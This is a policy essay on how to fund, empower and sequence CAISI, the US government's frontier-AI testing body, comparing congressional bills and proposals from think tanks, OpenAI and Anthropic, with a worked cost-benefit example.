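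The Institute for Progress calculated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. For $26 million a year, a "limited" CAISI could run basic evaluations for the main national-security risks. An "equipped" CAISI that could do all its tasks would need $84 million. Obernolte's bill would authorise less than either amount.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. After its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, the two budgets would pay for roughly 60 and 185 people. Less than $6 million of the larger budget would go on computing, which may be too little for thorough elicitation. But running a model costs much less than training one, and specialists are probably harder to get than processors.

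The administration could find much of this money without waiting for Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take just under a tenth of the flexible part, though NIST's other laboratories would lose that amount. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund some of NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships, but CAISI would be less independent if it came to rely on donations from the companies it tests.

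The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious, enlarged centre called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Much of the set-up work would go into a computing facility secure enough to protect a developer's model weights from theft by foreign intelligence services. The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 processors, whereas xAI has trained models on 200,000. The plan allows at least 18 months to reach full capacity. Its target of early 2027 is no longer possible with CAISI on its present budget.

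The Federation would also make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the right to call emergency meetings and send warnings for the president's daily intelligence briefing. This might have helped more in June than a larger budget, because it would have given CAISI a way to join the discussion.

Lawmakers are also discussing where in government CAISI belongs. Obernolte's bill would order a study of moving it out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered other departments, such as Energy, because Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise. But a move would disrupt CAISI's work for months and wouldn't by itself make anyone act on its findings.

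CNAS proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. It also recommends contingency plans, joint exercises with companies, and reviews after each incident. It hopes these measures will reinforce one another, so that officials who have dealt with one incident know better what to watch for next. CNAS doesn't estimate what its plan would cost.

### Proposals for new powers and disclosure

On 4 June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license independent verification organisations to audit models. Transformer notes that frontier companies would have to hire one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow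 its recommendations. In the worked example, the audits would raise the share of dangerous models that someone catches but leave the government with no power to stop them.

The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most Democrats found this too broad, and the draft lost nearly all chance of passing in the current Congress.

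Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One of these is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The Act mainly addresses the transparency gap.

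Another House bill from the same week, proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, would give the government authority to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, so the next versions may treat state laws differently.

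Two leading developers have also published plans. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and federal agencies could not use models that had skipped evaluation. But CAISI could recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

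In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis of the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The worked example shows how much the deadline rule could matter. Suppose Congress went further than OpenAI and let CAISI block models that failed the 90 percent test, but CAISI finished only three in four evaluations on time. The expected loss would be about 3.6 if the remaining models were released untested, and about 2.2 if they had to wait. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, which would burden developers less than an open-ended wait.

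Anthropic has proposed stronger government powers than OpenAI has. Its June framework, which Khan compares to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails. In November its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. His proposals would also require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule.

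The waiting period would cover internal use, which tests before public release can miss, and would give evaluators time to do more than a quick check. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Anthropic would have to obey the rule too, though competitors may suspect that a rule written by a leading developer would suit its author best.

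| Proposal | Gap it mainly addresses | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | capacity | $20 million a year and a basis in law for CAISI | approved by a House committee in June |
| Draft Great American AI Act | capacity and transparency | $100 million for CAISI, licensed auditors | discussion draft, with parts now in separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | transparency | audits and incident reports | introduced in the House in July |
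| House "kill switch" bill | authority | power to shut down or restrict models | unveiled in July |
| Institute for Progress | capacity | $84 million a year for CAISI | recommendation |
| Federation of American Scientists | capacity | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | recommendation |
| CNAS | capacity and authority | CAISI as lead agency, fallback plan for mandatory testing | recommendation |
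| OpenAI | capacity and transparency | mandatory evaluation without a power to block | company proposal |
| Amodei | authority | power to block training, waiting period | outline for legislation |

### The case for staying voluntary

Many Republicans would leave the main responsibility for AI safety with the companies. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in television interviews in September that the companies building AI have a corporate responsibility to make it safe. When Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks replied that Anthropic was free to slow down by itself.

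The best argument for this position is that voluntary agreements can produce results sooner than legal duties. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements while Congress was still debating whether to give it a legal basis. Legal duties can take years to become usable. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Frontier models change much faster than that, so a definition that suits today's models could be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

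Voluntary arrangements can also adapt quickly. CAISI can ask for a new kind of access as soon as it wants one, whereas changing a binding rule normally requires public notice, a comment period, and published reasons. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they take time.

However, developers are least likely to cooperate when the stakes are highest. A developer will readily fix a fault that takes an afternoon to repair, but it has much more reason to dispute a test result that would delay its best model for three months while a competitor catches up. The worked example assumed that developers heeded a random two-thirds of failed tests. If the ignored third included most of the truly dangerous models, voluntary testing would do much less good than in the example. Voluntary agreements are a good reason to start testing now, but officials also need a plan for when a developer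 refuses, which is why CNAS wants them to prepare one.

### Whether mandatory testing would protect large companies

A company with billions of dollars in revenue can absorb the expense of a compliance department and a month's delay, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash may not survive them. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it became able to compete with the leading developers. The burden on start-ups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays, and the blueprint leaves both open.

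OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated models could have a similar effect. If CAISI had time to test only the biggest companies' models, agencies would have to buy from those companies, however good a smaller rival's model was.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by giving smaller developers fewer duties. This is sensible for paperwork, but the danger of a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Applying the same test to every model above a certain capability, with the government paying for it, would be fairer. CAISI could also guarantee to test a start-up's model within the same number of weeks as Google's. Both measures would cost public money, so they depend on closing the capacity gap first.

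### Whether the money should go to defence

Some people would rather spend the money on making society more resilient, for instance by improving hospitals' computer security or detecting new diseases sooner. Their case is strong because, if Chinese open-weight models are four to eight months behind the American frontier, blocking a dangerous American model may only delay the problem by that long. Better security also helps protect a hospital against attacks that use any model, including models that no American agency will be able to test in advance.

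Suppose, in the worked example, that better defences halve the loss from releasing a dangerous model, from 100 to 50. With no power to delay and no test, the expected loss falls from 10 to 5. The 90 percent test together with the power to delay would now save 4.05, compared with 8.55 before. Resilience therefore partly substitutes for testing, and a government that invested heavily in it could reasonably spend less on CAISI.

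But resilience also makes imperfect tests more useful. If each missed model does half as much harm, acting on the weak test gives a loss of 2.95, compared with 4.5 from delaying everything. Before, missed models did so much harm that a government had to ignore the weak test. Officials who can tolerate some mistakes can use mediocre evidence, which may be the only kind available for the newest models.

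Defenders also need to know what to defend against. UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 showed that small organisations might soon face a model that could break into weakly defended networks by itself. Khan also warns that attackers may advance faster than defenders in some areas of biology. Testing costs little enough that the government rarely has to choose between funding it and funding defence. Even $84 million a year would pay for only a small part of securing the country's hospitals.

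### Why the order matters

Most of these plans are lists of things the government should do. Khan argues that the items on OpenAI's list have to be done in order, because the most important requirements depend on methods and institutions that nobody has built yet. Congress could require an evaluation of whether people might lose control of a model, but there is no agreed way to measure this, or to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, a related quantity, varied widely with the method.

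The table sets out what each of the main requirements depends on, largely following Khan's analysis.

| Requirement | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans and test reports | very little, since California's law and the EU code offer templates |
| Whistleblower protection | a clear definition of the risks that employees may report |
| Incident reporting | an agreed definition of a serious incident |
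| Yearly outside audits | common standards and enough qualified auditors |
| Mandatory CAISI evaluation | reliable tests, specialist staff, classified computers and a threshold |
| Ban on federal use of unevaluated models | a recognised evaluation that every developer can obtain |
| Federal override of state laws | a federal system that already works |

A mistake in the order would do the most damage in the last row. Congress can override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. In the meantime, companies would be free of California's rules and have no working federal rules to follow. OpenAI says that the override should come with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually. But Congress could enact a framework long before anybody could carry it out. Under the draft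 Great American AI Act, the override would have lasted three years. If a stronger CAISI took 18 months to build, as the Federation of American Scientists estimates, half of that time would pass before it was ready.

Disclosure can start soonest, but Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to redact. The yearly auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. A law could fix much of this by listing exactly what a report must contain and requiring an unredacted copy for a regulator, though the regulator would still need staff who could understand the report.

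Qualified auditors are also scarce, and Khan questions whether the government needs to create an industry of them. Private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with cloud software. With only about five frontier developers, CAISI could do the work itself, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when auditors are paid by the companies they audit. But CAISI is short of the same experts, and the workload will grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private auditors may be reasonable.

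### Which step should come first

Khan considers measurement the basis for everything else. Thresholds, audits and safety reports mean little if nobody can measure the danger they address, and whoever designs the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers. Some of that collaboration is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies, but the first practical step is for CAISI to hire enough specialists of its own to reject methods that make models look safer than they are.

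Even people who think the next models are very likely to be dangerous have reason to put testers first in the American case. In the worked example, a 10 percent chance of danger was enough to make the power to delay worth more than the test, which suggests that power should come first. But the US government already has a crude version of that power. It used export controls in June, on doubtful legal grounds, and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 by asking. It lacked a sound technical judgement and a rule that made officials wait for one.

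Several early steps don't need a new law. The administration could appoint a permanent director for CAISI, move money to it from elsewhere in NIST, and require a written assessment from CAISI before any department restricts a model. An emergency exception could let officials act for a few days while the testers worked. Congress could meanwhile start work on a legal right of access to models and records. It doesn't need to wait for perfect tests, because testers need access to develop better ones, and voluntary agreements could end at any time.

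A permanent power to block releases, and any override of state laws, could depend on proof that CAISI is ready. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review the enlarged centre after three years. The same office could certify that CAISI finishes its evaluations on time and catches dangerous abilities that testers have planted in trial models.

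If the power to block depends on CAISI's readiness, opponents could stop it from ever taking effect by underfunding CAISI. Congress could guard against this by setting a date on which a limited power to delay each model by at most a few weeks begins, whether or not CAISI is ready. The override of state laws should have no such date, so that anyone who wants a single national system has a reason to fund the testers it needs.
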